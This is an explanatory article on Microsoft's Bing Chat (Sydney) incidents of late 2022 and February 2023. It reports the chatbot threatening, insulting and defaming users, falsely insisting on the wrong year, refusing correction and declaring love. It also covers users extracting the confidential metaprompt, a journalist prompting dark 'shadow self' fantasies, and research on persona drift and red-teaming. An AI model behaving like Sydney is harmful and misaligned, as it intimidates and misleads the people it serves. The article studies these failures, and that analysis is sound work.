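The directors removed Altman in November 2023, about a year after the India test, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. He returned within five days, after most of the staff threatened to leave. The India test was one of many complaints against him. Mowshowitz's summary of Hagey's article also includes his failure to tell the directors about ChatGPT before its release, his undisclosed ownership of OpenAI's start-up investment fund, and a claim that the legal department had exempted a later model, GPT-4 Turbo, from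 the safety board's review. OpenAI's head lawyer denied saying this. Altman also allegedly told one director that McCauley wanted Toner off the board, when she had said no such thing. Mowshowitz considers this sufficient reason by itself to remove him, although it is unrelated to product safety.

The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI, reached a compatible conclusion. Its published summary, quoted in Fortune (2024), found that the removal followed a "loss of trust" and "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security". OpenAI released only that summary, and the New Yorker reports that many current and former employees were shocked at how little it disclosed, so the finding can't show how much any one episode mattered. But it fits what the directors have said since. In a deposition played in May 2026 at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI,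 McCauley testified that "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". Piedmont Exedra's report of that day's hearing says she described resistance to oversight and repeated crises, and doesn't mention India. Murati also complained in recorded testimony that Altman told different people opposite things, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*.

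The directors therefore treated the India test as evidence about his candour when they removed him. None of these accounts describes them asking Microsoft, after they learned of the breach, what its chatbot had been saying to users.

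## What happened after the public launch?

Microsoft presented the new Bing to nearly 100 journalists and analysts at its headquarters in Redmond, Washington, on 7 February 2023, as Oreskovic (2023) reported in *4 key takeaways after using Microsoft’s OpenAI-powered search*. The limited preview opened the same day, on desktop only, and Microsoft let people in from the waitlist over the following days. At first, Microsoft did not limit the length of conversations or the number of messages a user could send per day, according to Windows Central's *Bing Chat now supports 15 chats per session and 150 per day*.

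Factual errors came to light early. In *Bing*, a blog post of 15 February that collected the first reports, Willison (2023) describes how Dmitri Brereton checked the answers in Microsoft's launch demonstration. Brereton found that the chatbot had made up many of the figures in a summary of the clothing company Gap's accounts. Users soon began discussing news coverage of such mistakes with the chatbot itself.

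On 8 February Kevin Liu, a student at Stanford, got the chatbot to disclose its metaprompt. Marvin von Hagen, a 23-year-old student in Germany, did the same a day later and posted a screenshot on Twitter. The disclosures made public the name Sydney, which the chatbot had instructions to keep confidential. Microsoft later confirmed that the metaprompt was genuine.

### A question about a film

On 12 February a Reddit user called Curious_Evolver asked the chatbot where *Avatar* was showing that day. The chatbot took this to mean the 2009 film, so the user specified the sequel, *The Way of Water*, which had been in cinemas since December. The chatbot replied that the sequel was not out yet and would open on 16 December 2022. When the user asked for the date, it correctly gave 12 February 2023. The user pointed out that December 2022 was in the past, and the chatbot changed its answer, saying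 the year was 2022.

When the user said their phone showed 2023, the chatbot suggested that the phone might have a virus. Soon it wrote "You are wasting my time and yours", then called the user unreasonable and stubborn. The user asked why it sounded aggressive and said they had meant well throughout. The chatbot replied that the user had "not been a good user" and ended with an ultimatum to admit the mistake and apologise, stop arguing, or start a new conversation "with a better attitude". Clickable buttons under the message offered the first two options.

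In the exchange that Willison quotes, the user had only told the chatbot, correctly, that it was wrong, without insulting it or asking about its rules. The chatbot accused the user of wasting time at about the user's eighth message, but Willison calls his excerpts highlights, so he may have left out some messages. He had no independent proof that the screenshots were real, but he thought they were because they resembled other reports and the user's comment history looked ordinary.

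Other odd conversations were not hostile. A second Reddit user asked the chatbot to recall their previous session. It claimed that it could, but produced an empty box. When the user asked how forgetting made it feel, it said it felt "sad and scared". That question invited an answer about feelings, but the chatbot had already falsely claimed to remember the session.

By 14 February the press was covering the story. Fortune (2023) reported that the people using the preview included hackers trying to uncover the chatbot's secrets and others who wanted to know film times or the date.

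### The conversations of 14 to 16 February

Five days after posting the instructions, von Hagen was joking with some friends about what AIs probably thought of each of them, and he asked Bing what it knew about him. According to Time's *Bing's AI Is Threatening Users. That’s No Laughing Matter* (2023), Bing listed his public details correctly and called him a "potential threat to my integrity and confidentiality". In the version Willison reproduces, Bing had searched the web and found his tweets about the metaprompt.

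In that version, von Hagen also asked a more pointed question, which was whether protecting its rules from him mattered more to the chatbot than not harming him. It replied that the rules were more important, that it would not harm him "unless you harm me first", and that it would report him to the authorities if he tried to hack it again. The best-known line of the episode was therefore partly a response to the choice he gave it. The Day's *Microsoft's AI chatbot might love you or hate you* quotes yet another wording, "a threat to my security and privacy", so he probably asked more than once and got a similar answer each time.

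On the evening of 14 February, the New York Times technology columnist Kevin Roose talked to the chatbot for two hours. His column about the conversation also ran in The Irish Times as *I’m deeply frightened by Bing’s artificial intelligence after testing it. Here’s why* (2023). Roose first asked the chatbot its name, then its code name and its instructions, which it politely declined to give. According to Fortune (2023), the chatbot also said early in the transcript that inappropriate requests made it "feel sad and angry".

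Roose then brought up the "shadow self", psychologist Carl Jung's term for the part of the mind that people hide and repress. After some prodding, the chatbot wrote that such a self would be tired of its rules and want to be free, powerful and alive. Roose kept asking, and it listed hacking computers and spreading propaganda among the things it would do. When he asked about the most extreme acts, it mentioned engineering a deadly virus and stealing nuclear access codes. A filter then appeared to replace that message with an error notice.

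After about an hour, the chatbot told Roose that its name was really Sydney and it was in love with him. Roose said he was happily married. It insisted that he and his wife did not love each other and had just had a "boring Valentine's Day dinner". He asked for help buying a rake to see whether it could go back to being a search engine. It gave him sensible advice and some links, then returned to the subject of love.

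Roose acknowledged that he had pushed the chatbot "out of its comfort zone" to test its limits. It described dark fantasies after he asked for them, so they are weak evidence of how it treated ordinary users. He did not ask for the declaration of love, though, and the chatbot continued with it after he tried to change the subject. But the declaration followed an hour of questions about the chatbot's desires, which someone looking for a restaurant would be unlikely to ask.

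Matt O'Brien, a technology reporter for the Associated Press, had a hostile conversation with Bing Chat on 15 February. He writes in *Is Bing too belligerent?* that the chatbot complained about past news coverage of its mistakes, denied the mistakes and threatened to expose him for spreading falsehoods. When he asked it to explain itself, it compared him to Hitler, Pol Pot and Stalin. It also told him he had an ugly face and bad teeth, and claimed to have evidence connecting him with a murder in the 1990s.

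Accounts differ slightly on what set this off. According to Fortune (2023), the chatbot complained about the press after its accuracy was challenged. Allyn (2023), in *How Microsoft's experiment in artificial intelligence tech backfired*, reports that the insults began only after O'Brien asked whether Microsoft should "pull the plug" because so many answers were inaccurate. Either way, O'Brien was criticising the product, as a reporter or dissatisfied customer might, and wasn't asking it to play a role. When he later requested a comment, the chatbot wrote that it didn't recall comparing anyone to Hitler and asked the agency not to "cherry-pick the negative examples".

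The philosopher Seth Lazar posted a screen recording on 16 February. Time reports that it shows the chatbot writing "I can blackmail you, I can threaten you, I can hack you", and similar threats, before the messages disappeared. The evidence for what came before the threats is Lazar's tweet, which My Modern Met reproduces. He wrote that the chatbot had threatened to kill him "for exposing its plans to @kevinroose". Roose's conversation had evidently come up, but the tweet doesn't show who raised it or how hard Lazar had pressed the chatbot. The words Time quotes don't include a threat to kill.

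### How closely did February match November?

The table sets Deepa Gupta's complaint from India beside three of the February conversations.

| Conversation | Trigger | Claim | Threat | Refusal of correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gupta, November 2022 | Gupta called the robot Sophia the better AI | Its creator was on a secret mission to stop Sophia | None, but it called Gupta "powerless" and "doomed" | It said it did not "need or want" feedback |
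| *Avatar* user, 12 February | The user asked where a film was showing | The year was 2022 | To end the conversation | It blamed the user's phone and demanded an apology |
| Von Hagen, 14 February | He asked its opinion of him, days after publishing its instructions | He had hacked it and might have malicious intentions | To report him to the authorities | He did not try to correct it |
| O'Brien, 15 February | He questioned its accuracy | He was a liar with links to a murder | To expose him | It denied its errors and claimed to produce only facts |

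The chatbot's manner was much the same in November and February. It wrote strings of short sentences beginning with "You" or "I", used many adjectives to describe the user's faults, and praised itself. It got worse when users objected. The *Avatar* dispute also closely resembles the 5 December exchange in the same forum thread about who ran Twitter. In both, the chatbot started from an out-of-date fact and explained away the user's evidence, blaming a forged tweet in the Twitter exchange and a faulty phone in the *Avatar* dispute.

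The chatbot's messages differed more. Nobody in February published anything like the story of Sophia and the secret mission, and the accounts of the Indian thread contain no declaration of love. In November the chatbot told Gupta that nobody would listen to a complaint about it, while in February it threatened to complain about von Hagen. It had also looked up von Hagen and found out who he was and what he had posted, but nothing in the published excerpts from November suggests that it had any information about Gupta.

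Rubino overstated the match when he wrote in Windows Central that everything in the Indian thread was "exactly what happened this month". Willison was closer when he described the shared behaviour as arguing, gaslighting and, in Gupta's case, an obsession with a fictional battle. Someone at Microsoft who had read the thread in November could have foreseen the quarrel about *Avatar* and an exchange like O'Brien's, but could not easily have foreseen Roose's conversation or a chatbot that searched for its critics by name.

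In an interview the week of the launch, Jordi Ribas told O'Brien that Microsoft had obtained OpenAI's technology more than a year earlier and had quickly found it too inaccurate for search. O'Brien identifies this technology as GPT-3.5 and says it powered the new Bing, but Microsoft later confirmed that the new Bing used GPT-4. Ribas or O'Brien may have confused the two models. But if Microsoft had GPT-3.5 that early, it is another candidate for the older model Gupta was talking to in the India trial. Ribas added that in November the technology "still was not at the level that we needed", referring to its wrong answers.

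### Microsoft's response

Microsoft first addressed the hostile replies on the night of 15 February in *The new Bing & Edge*, a post about the first week of the preview. Microsoft said that in sessions of 15 or more questions, the chatbot could become repetitive or users could provoke it into replies outside its "designed tone". It blamed this on the chatbot getting confused in long sessions and tending to reflect the user's tone. It also said most people would not run into the problem because it took "a lot of prompting".

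The published conversations only partly fit this description. Roose's was very long, and he did a lot of prompting. But O'Brien found the chatbot defensive "after just a handful of questions" about its past mistakes, and the *Avatar* user had no aggressive tone for it to reflect. The chatbot's threat to von Hagen opens with a greeting, so it seems to have come in the first reply of a conversation.

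Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose that his conversation with Bing was "part of the learning process" and that such things would be "impossible to discover in the lab". He also said that Microsoft might experiment with limiting the length of conversations, as Mollman (2023) reported in *Unnerving interactions with ChatGPT and the new Bing*. Mollman compared Scott's remark about the lab with Gupta's complaint. The comparison is fair for the insults and the refusal to accept correction, but Gupta was not in a lab either, and Scott was talking about an unusually long and personal conversation.

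On 17 February, Microsoft capped conversations at five turns per session and 50 turns per day. After the fifth turn, users had to clear the conversation and start again. The chatbot also began to decline questions it would have answered a week earlier. When users asked about its feelings, the name Sydney or its rules, it replied that it preferred not to continue the conversation.

A five-turn limit would have ended Roose's conversation long before the chatbot declared its love, and the *Avatar* user's before the ultimatum. It would not have prevented a threat in the first reply, so Microsoft had to rely on the new refusals for questions like von Hagen's.

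Many users were angry about the limits. Windows Central's *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further* describes a backlash on social media, where some people called the restricted chatbot useless. Others complained that Microsoft had "lobotomized" it, and a few of them believed it was sentient. On 21 February, four days after imposing the cap, Microsoft said it had heard from many people who wanted longer chats back. It raised the limits to six turns per session and 60 per day. In the same post, which TipRanks quotes, the company attributed the original cap to "a handful of cases" in which long sessions had confused the model.

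The next day, Microsoft extended the preview to its smartphone apps, still with a waitlist. The Associated Press's *Despite strange A.I. behavior and major fixes* (2023) noted that less than a week had passed since the fixes.

Microsoft soon raised the limits further. The daily limit rose to 100 turns on 24 February, according to Neowin's *Bing Chat now supports 100 daily turns in Microsoft's latest update* (2023). Neowin's *Bing Chat now has eight turns for each session* (2023) reported the new session limit in early March, and Digital Trends (2023) reported 10 turns per session and 120 per day on 8 March. Microsoft then raised the limits to 15 turns per session and 150 per day, and eventually allowed 30 turns per session. It had originally linked the chatbot's problems to sessions that reached 15 questions, so by then it must have been relying on other changes to keep the chatbot civil.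 Yusuf Mehdi, the vice president who announced several of the increases, credited "steady progress" by the engineers.

### How common were the hostile conversations?

Microsoft published no count of hostile replies. Mehdi told NPR in *Microsoft’s new AI chatbot has been saying some ‘crazy and unhinged things’* (2023) that they were "a handful of examples" in a preview that had reached a million testers. He didn't explain how the company had counted them. If he meant the cases that people had publicised, his estimate leaves out hostile replies that users never shared.

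In its notice about the cap, Microsoft said that about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages, and that the vast majority of users found their answers within five turns. The 1% figure is a poor guide to how many conversations turned hostile, because some became hostile well before the fiftieth message and many long ones may have stayed friendly.

In a later post, *The New Bing and Edge*, Mehdi reports more than 45 million chats in about the first month, at roughly three per session, or about 15 million sessions. If one session in 10,000 had gone badly, a rate chosen only for illustration, there would have been about 1,500 bad conversations. That is far more than the press described, yet most users would never have seen one. Microsoft had already imposed the cap for most of that month.

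Microsoft reported that 71% of users had given the AI-powered answers a "thumbs up" in the first seven days. It did not give separate figures for the chat and the summaries on the search page, or say how many people had submitted ratings. The week also ended before most of the famous conversations became public. An overall rating like this could easily hide rare failures, such as insults to one user in a thousand.

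The only available comparison is an informal one with ChatGPT. Willison observed that ChatGPT had been public since the end of November without producing nearly the range of strange screenshots that Bing had in a few days. O'Brien described ChatGPT as far less likely to insult people. Journalists were looking harder for trouble in Bing by mid-February, which would exaggerate the difference, but people had also spent months trying to make ChatGPT misbehave.

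### What harm did it do?

The documented harm is mostly distress. Roose had trouble sleeping after his conversation, and O'Brien told NPR he was "deeply unsettled" even though he knew the chatbot could not think or feel. Neither man reported a lasting effect.

The chatbot also made false and damaging statements about real people, the most serious of which was the murder allegation against O'Brien. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, told O'Brien that it was "disingenuous" of Microsoft to treat the failures as a matter of tone, because the chatbot sometimes defamed people and could suggest that users harm others. The article gives no example of a user acting on such a suggestion. The chatbot made the murder allegation to O'Brien himself, the public learned of it from his report, and no one described a stranger reading it in Bing and believing it.

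None of the published accounts describes the chatbot carrying out a threat. As far as is known, it did not report von Hagen to anyone or blackmail Lazar. Time notes that it also claimed to a journalist from The Verge that it had spied on Microsoft employees through their webcams, but that there was no evidence for this. Roose explained that it could only talk about destructive acts. Von Hagen did not feel at risk from the chatbot, but said he was "scared in the long term" by what more capable systems might do.

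The conversations that became public were mainly those of journalists, a student, an academic and Reddit users who enjoyed trying new software. Most of them understood roughly what they were talking to, and some were deliberately testing its limits. The million testers presumably also included people who were lonely, very young or in a mental health crisis, for whom an hour of insults or declarations of love could have been much worse. No one published evidence about how the chatbot affected them.

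## Why did the chatbot turn hostile?

Neither Microsoft nor OpenAI has published how it trained the model behind Sydney, so every explanation of the hostility involves some guesswork. People have blamed long conversations, weaker tuning than ChatGPT's, a character Microsoft gave the chatbot, and web searches that returned news about the chatbot itself. Several of these could be true at once, since one might explain why a quarrel began and another why it got worse. Deepa Gupta's complaint helps test these explanations because it dates from November 2022, when there was no news coverage of Sydney's behaviour and no crowd of people trying to provoke it.

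### Long conversations

Microsoft blamed long sessions and the model's tendency to reflect the user's tone, and Jordi Ribas again cited session length on Microsoft's search blog. If these two causes fully explain the hostility, short conversations should stay civil and polite users should rarely be insulted.

Length could plausibly matter because of attention, the process by which a language model calculates how much weight to give every earlier piece of the text each time it generates a word. The weights add up to one, so each piece gets less on average as the text grows. If the metaprompt is 1,000 words long and each turn adds 200, the metaprompt makes up 83% of the text after one turn, 50% after five and 25% after 15. Real models don't spread their attention evenly, so these figures only illustrate how the conversation comes to outweigh the instructions.

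Later experiments found a similar effect. In 2024, Li and colleagues had copies of the model LLaMA-2-70B talk to each other and saw a significant change from the assigned character within eight rounds, according to *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026). That is well short of the 15 questions at which Microsoft said problems appeared. According to *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026), Li and colleagues suspected that attention to the original instructions was fading, and later researchers found that several other kinds of model also follow instructions less well as conversations grow.

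But a model that forgets its instructions could just as easily become dull or repetitive. The same paper cites a finding that models that forget a user's instructions return to their default way of replying, which for most chatbots is polite. Conversation length therefore explains Sydney's hostility only if something in its training or instructions had already made hostile replies fairly likely. It also can't explain the threat to Marvin von Hagen, which seems to have come in the first reply.

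### How one defensive reply leads to another

The *Avatar* conversation of 12 February shows how a quarrel can grow while the user stays polite. A language model's output depends on the kind of text it appears to be continuing. Suppose, for simplicity, that there are only two kinds, a help-desk exchange and a quarrel, and that the model starts by assigning a 1% probability to the conversation being a quarrel.

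Each new message changes the odds that the conversation is a quarrel rather than a help-desk exchange. If a message is of a kind ten times as common in quarrels, it multiplies those odds by ten. The table uses invented factors of 2 for a mild objection from the user and 10 for a defensive reply from the chatbot. It leaves out the chatbot's original mistake about the release date, because a polite help desk can get a date wrong too.

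| Message | Factor | Probability of a quarrel, starting from 1% | The same, starting from 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user asks where the film is showing | none | 1% | 0.01% |
| The user points out that December 2022 has passed | 2 | 2% | 0.02% |
| The chatbot insists that the year is 2022 | 10 | 17% | 0.2% |
| The user says their phone shows 2023 | 2 | 29% | 0.4% |
| The chatbot suggests that the phone has a virus | 10 | 80% | 4% |

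If the probability of a quarrel starts at 1%, the odds are 1 to 99. The user's two objections together multiply those odds by 4, and the chatbot's two replies together multiply them by another 100. The odds are then 400 to 99, a probability of about 80%. If half of a chatbot's replies in a quarrel contain an insult, and none do in a help-desk exchange, the chance that the next reply is insulting has risen from 0.5% to about 40%.

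A model generates text partly at random, so its first defensive reply may be mostly due to chance. That reply then stays in the conversation and affects every later one until the user clears the chat. This is why limiting the number of turns can work without changing the model.

The last column shows the same messages with a model that training has made a hundred times less likely to start a quarrel. It reaches only 4%, which makes the chance of an insult about 2%. Better training would also make defensive replies rarer, so the real difference would probably be larger. Long conversations and weak tuning aren't really competing explanations, because the damage a long conversation can do depends on how likely the model was to quarrel at the outset.

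The same build-up can happen inside a single message, since a model generates each sentence to fit the ones before it. In the reply to Gupta that Fortune reprinted, six sentences in a row begin with "You" or "No one". Ko and Geiping cite a related experiment in which a model repeatedly paraphrased a text until it was alternating between two versions. The experimenters attributed this to next-word prediction reinforcing its own patterns. Even a first reply could open with a mild accusation and end in a threat this way.

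### Less tuning than ChatGPT

An essay in Communications of the ACM described Bing Chat and ChatGPT as "basically close siblings" and noted that ChatGPT misbehaved mostly when users tried to trick it. Both kept the conversation in their input, so the feedback in the table should have affected both. The obvious place to look for the difference is fine-tuning, the further training that turns a program for continuing text into a usable chatbot.

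Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, collected examples of Sydney's behaviour in *Bing chat is blatantly aggressively misaligned*. He was surprised at how bad the fine-tuning appeared to be, especially as many of the failures seemed new or worse than ChatGPT's. He also proposed a "scary hypothesis" that Bing Chat used a larger model and that such behaviour is harder to remove from larger models. As evidence, he cited *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, a 2022 paper he had worked on, which found that larger models more often expressed a desire to avoid being shut down.

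People who replied to Hubinger pointed out that the same paper had found that large models tended to agree with whatever the user seemed to believe, while Sydney argued with users about what year it was. OpenAI's release of GPT-4 in March 2023 is also evidence against his hypothesis, because it used a later version of the same model and no comparable run of hostile conversations followed. A model of that size could evidently be made polite, though not necessarily as easily as a smaller one.

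In a comment under Hubinger's post, Gwern claimed more specifically that Sydney had received no RLHF. By this account, Microsoft had been developing chatbots for years, and when OpenAI's new model arrived, it hurriedly replaced the old model with the new one and fine-tuned it on sample conversations. Gwern suggested that OpenAI might have been unwilling to share the user ratings it had collected for its own training.

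Training on sample conversations makes a model more likely to produce replies like the samples. Unlike RLHF, it doesn't penalize the model for scolding replies it generates itself. A model trained only on samples could handle ordinary questions well but still be unpredictable in an argument about the date if the samples contained no similar arguments. If the samples included people bickering, the model might have learned to imitate them.

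Gwern's evidence is indirect. Microsoft's launch presentation described programs for detecting harmful text and simulated conversations for finding problems, but nothing that clearly referred to RLHF. Parakhin often corrected false claims about Bing on Twitter but had not corrected this one. The Wall Street Journal later reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft that the model needed more training to reduce inaccurate or bizarre responses, which Gwern took as confirmation. But the presentation may have left RLHF out, and Parakhin's silence is weak evidence. "More training" could also mean additional RLHF for a model that had already received some. Ribas's account of how his team built the new Bing doesn't settle the question either, because he explains the search side in some detail but not how the model was trained to converse.

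Sydney's readiness to disagree supports Gwern's argument. Ko and Geiping note that researchers generally trace sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users and flattering them, to RLHF. Sydney accused a user of having a faulty phone rather than admit it had the date wrong, which doesn't seem like the behaviour of a chatbot that people had rated thousands of times on how pleasant it was. But a company can ask its raters to reward a different manner, and according to Parakhin, Microsoft wanted one. There is therefore fairly good evidence that Sydney was tuned less than ChatGPT, but much weaker evidence that it had no RLHF.

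### A character called Sydney

Parakhin returned to the subject in 2026, near the end of the Latent Space podcast interview *Shopify’s AI Phase Transition*. He was by then chief technology officer of Shopify, an e-commerce company. He said that Sydney's personality was deliberate and that his team had put a lot of effort into shaping it. He had learned the value of this at the Russian technology company Yandex, from its digital assistant Alice. He concluded from these experiments that a chatbot should be polite but "a little bit on edge", because that "draws people in".

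This was a casual remark more than three years after the event, and describing the edge as intentional makes the affair sound less like a failure. In February 2023 Parakhin had called the hostile behaviour a genuine surprise. Both statements can be true if the team wanted a slightly provocative companion and got one that threatened people. A commenter under Hubinger's post made a similar guess at the time, that Microsoft had simply trained the model to play a different character from ChatGPT's and had chosen it badly.

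Giving a chatbot a character can affect its replies in ways that go well beyond the traits its designers chose. The metaprompt gave the chatbot a name, a set of rules and an instruction to keep the name confidential. When a user asked about the rules, the text then contained the start of a familiar story in which someone tries to expose a machine with a secret. A model trained on many stories and forum threads can continue this one without any plan to harm the user.

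Ko and Geiping summarise a 2025 essay by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, who argues that chatbot training never fully defines the "assistant" character and that the model fills the gaps with patterns from the rest of its training. For a model developed in 2022, those patterns would have come largely from science fiction, customer-service scripts and older chatbots, because ChatGPT had not yet filled the internet with examples of a patient AI assistant.

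If the Sydney character caused the hostility, the chatbot should have sounded similar with very different users and been most hostile when the conversation turned to Sydney itself. The published conversations mostly fit this pattern. The *Avatar* dispute is an exception because the user only wanted to see a film, although a slightly abrasive character might well be slower to admit a mistake.

Changing the instructions should also have changed the behaviour. It seemed to improve once the chatbot began refusing to discuss its feelings and name, but Microsoft limited conversation length at about the same time, so the effects of the two changes are hard to separate.

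### Research on how a model's character shifts

Researchers have since measured something like a character inside language models. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) studied three openly available models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers listed 275 roles, such as consultant, jester and ghost, and wrote five sets of instructions for each. Each model answered the same 240 questions under every set, giving 1,200 answers per role, and also answered the questions as itself.

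As a model generates text, its internal calculations produce long lists of numbers called activations. Lu and colleagues averaged these over the answers in which a model was convincingly playing a role, which gave them one list, or vector, for that role. The method resembles one that Chen and colleagues had used earlier to find a "persona vector", a direction in the activations that corresponds to a particular character trait. Lu and colleagues then calculated:

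Assistant Axis = average activations when the model answers as itself − average activations across the fully played roles

A reply's position along this axis measures how close the model is to its usual character. The axis closely matched the main direction in which the roles differed. Consultants and reviewers were near one end of that direction, and ghosts and bards were near the other. The roles' positions along it correlated at above 0.92 between every pair of models.

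To test whether the axis affected behaviour, the researchers added numbers to the activations to push the models along it. A small push away from the assistant end made the models more willing to claim to be someone else, and a larger one often produced a mystical, theatrical style. During ordinary conversations, coding and practical questions kept the models near the assistant end, while emotionally vulnerable users and questions about the model's own nature moved them away from it. In one conversation with a simulated user in distress, Llama moved steadily away from its usual character and eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts. Keeping the activations within their normal range along the axis reduced harmful and bizarre replies. Lu and colleagues concluded that training only "loosely tethers" a model to its assistant character.

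Kevin Roose spent two hours asking about Sydney's hidden desires, the kind of conversation that moved these models away from their usual character. Gupta's conversation began with a comparison between the chatbot and another AI. In the thread, the chatbot twice tried to say goodbye, saying first that it needed "to transcend" and then "to ascend". This resembles the mystical style that appeared when the researchers pushed a model far from its usual character. The *Avatar* conversation again fits this explanation poorly, because a question about cinema times should have kept a model close to its usual assistant character.

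Ko and Geiping's experiment bears on Microsoft's claim that the model reflected the user's tone. They had seven models debate 20 controversial topics, for 20 turns per debate, against either a copy of themselves or another model. When copies of the same model debated, they settled into a style distinctive to that model, whatever the topic. The squared distance between a model's final replies and those of the most similar other model was 1.5 to 4.1 times the spread among the model's own replies. When two different models debated, each moved towards the other's style, but by unequal amounts. Claude Haiku changed little and strongly influenced its partners, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced.

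Models pick up a user's style, as Microsoft said, but they also have habits that appear with every user. Sydney wrote in much the same way to a Reddit user, a reporter and a tester in India, which suggests that its own habits mattered more than the users' tone.

These findings apply to Sydney only by analogy. Nobody outside Microsoft and OpenAI has had access to its activations, and the experiments used later models, which talked to simulated users or to each other. Lu and colleagues' work gives some reason to expect a similar structure in older models, because they found nearly the same directions in Gemma before it had any chatbot training. The structure therefore seems to come from ordinary text, which GPT-4 also learned from. But the models they tested had a well-established assistant character to move away from. If Microsoft deliberately made Sydney edgy, the chatbot may have started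 some distance from that character before the user typed anything.

### Searches that returned news about Sydney

After the public launch, Bing Chat could find what people had written about it and add that text to the model's input. An article describing Sydney as a chatbot that threatens its critics gives the model an example to continue, and if the user is one of those critics, the article also identifies them as an opponent. Gwern described this as a loop in which web pages served as a memory for a chatbot that otherwise had none.

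The chatbot's threat to von Hagen is the best example, because it had found his tweets about its instructions. In another case, from Hubinger's collection, a user asked Bing to translate some text after removing the mention of its source. The user reported that Bing found the source anyway and responded with hostility. In a third case, the chatbot began calling a user its enemy when the user mentioned the chatbot's vulnerability to prompt injection, the trick of hiding instructions in ordinary text. This case is less clear, because the user brought up the subject and the chatbot didn't need to search for it.

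Web search explains how the chatbot knew whom to accuse and of what, and it may have made the quarrels of mid-February more frequent, but it doesn't explain why the chatbot accused people at all. The *Avatar* conversation took place two days before von Hagen's case, and nothing in it suggests that the chatbot had read about itself. Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #1*, his collection of examples from the same month, that von Hagen's case "could be said to have started it all", which makes search look more important than it was.

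### What the November complaint rules out

Gupta's complaint confirms this. When Gupta posted it on 23 November, the chatbot was already insulting people, but there was no press coverage of a hostile Sydney for its searches to find, only a few obscure posts that mentioned the name.

The complaint also casts doubt on Microsoft's explanation, though less decisively. Gupta reported that the rudeness followed a remark about Sophia, and that remark was hardly aggressive. Nobody knows how many turns came before it, so the session may have been long. Gupta's swearing and the chatbot's earlier insults could have made the later replies worse, but neither could have caused the first rude one.

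Weak tuning fits the complaint whichever model Gupta was using. An early GPT-4 in November had probably received no more tuning than the version Microsoft launched in February, and an older model may have had less. The chatbot's character also fits, because Microsoft was already calling it Sydney and its replies already had a recognisable style.

Parakhin told Latent Space in 2026 that the first version of Sydney in India had run on Turing-Megatron, a model Microsoft developed with Nvidia, rather than on an OpenAI model. He said some users thought it was a prank with people typing the answers, and that users were already complaining that the chatbot was "gaslighting" them.

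If he remembers this correctly, some of the behaviour appeared before Microsoft had GPT-4, and the most likely cause is something Microsoft kept when it changed models, such as the chatbot's character, instructions or sample conversations. That would remove much of the support for Hubinger's worry about more capable models. It would also make it less likely that Gupta was talking to GPT-4, since the case for that rested partly on the fact that nobody seemed to have made similar complaints about the older models.

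However, Parakhin's recollection conflicts with what he said in 2023, when Semafor reported that he was unaware early testers had had these problems. It also fits poorly with the accounts of Warren's sources, who remembered the older versions as having much less personality. He may have been thinking of Gupta's thread and dated it too early. His recollection alone isn't enough evidence to shift the blame from one model to another.

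The chatbot most likely turned hostile because Microsoft gave a lightly tuned model a character that was quick to take offence, and each hostile reply then raised the chance of another. It is not known how lightly the model was tuned, or whether the tuning was brief, of the wrong kind or deliberately aimed at an edgy manner. Someone could find out by running the same conversations on the November model with and without the Sydney instructions, then repeating the test on the version OpenAI released in March. Only Microsoft and OpenAI have had access to the models needed, and neither has published such a test.

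## Why did testing before launch not stop it?

Microsoft tested Bing Chat for months before the launch. According to Matsakis, Brad Smith, the company's president, wrote that researchers, policy experts and engineers had built "bespoke measurement pipelines" for it and that much of this work was "without precedent". Yet within a week of the launch the chatbot was insulting people who asked about film times. The most likely reasons are that Microsoft mainly measured other kinds of harm and that its simulated users did not argue with the chatbot as real ones did.

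### Microsoft's procedure

In its safeguards document, Microsoft divides its safety work into identifying possible harms, measuring how often they occur, and mitigating them. The company last updated the document in April 2023, so it may have adopted some of the methods described there after the launch.

The search for possible harms began with red-teaming, in which experts deliberately try to make a system produce harmful output. In late summer 2022, Microsoft and OpenAI red-teamed a version of GPT-4 that had no added safeguards. Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, said the company had people probe the "raw model" as soon as it arrived, according to Chambers in Technology Record.

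Hanna Wallach, who led the research on harmful content for Bing Chat, described the first results on a 2023 Microsoft Research podcast. An internal ethics committee had run a rapid evaluation, which she said was only a starting point. The committee found that GPT-4 was much more fluent than GPT-3 and reasoned better, but it also found risks such as stereotyping, invented facts, highly persuasive language and easier access to dangerous scientific knowledge. Wallach didn't mention hostility towards users. The testers used the raw model without the Sydney instructions, so they had little chance of seeing the hostility if the Sydney character helped to cause it.

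Experts then did "numerous rounds" of red-teaming on Bing Chat itself, to learn how people might exploit it. Other testers looked for faults without trying to attack it. These testers were the most likely to run into a quarrel like the one about *Avatar*, but Microsoft doesn't report how many there were, how long they talked to the chatbot or what they found.

Red-teaming can show that a harm is possible, but not how common it is. To estimate that, Microsoft used a partly automated procedure:

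1. Experts wrote templates for conversations that could lead to a particular kind of harmful content.
2. A language model played the user, following a template, and chatted with Bing.
3. GPT-4 labelled the conversations as harmful or not, using guidelines that Microsoft had adapted from those of expert linguists.
4. Staff compared GPT-4's labels with human ones and revised the guidelines until the two largely agreed.
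5. Microsoft used GPT-4's labels to calculate a score for how well Bing avoided the harm.

*A Framework for Automated Measurement of Responsible AI Harms in Generative AI* (2023), by Magooda, Helyar and colleagues at Microsoft, including Wallach, explains the scoring in more detail. The score is the "defect rate", the share of conversations that meet the definition of a defect. For violent content, experts might use a scale from 1 to 10 and count anything at 7 or above as a defect. If 12 of 2,000 simulated conversations reached 7, the defect rate would be 0.6%.

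Microsoft's main mitigations at the launch were the metaprompt, the classifiers and the waitlist.

### What the tests measured

Microsoft names jailbreaks (attempts to get round the safeguards), harmful content and ungrounded content (statements that the chatbot's sources don't support) as examples of the harms it measured. It doesn't mention hostility towards the user or the effect of long sessions.

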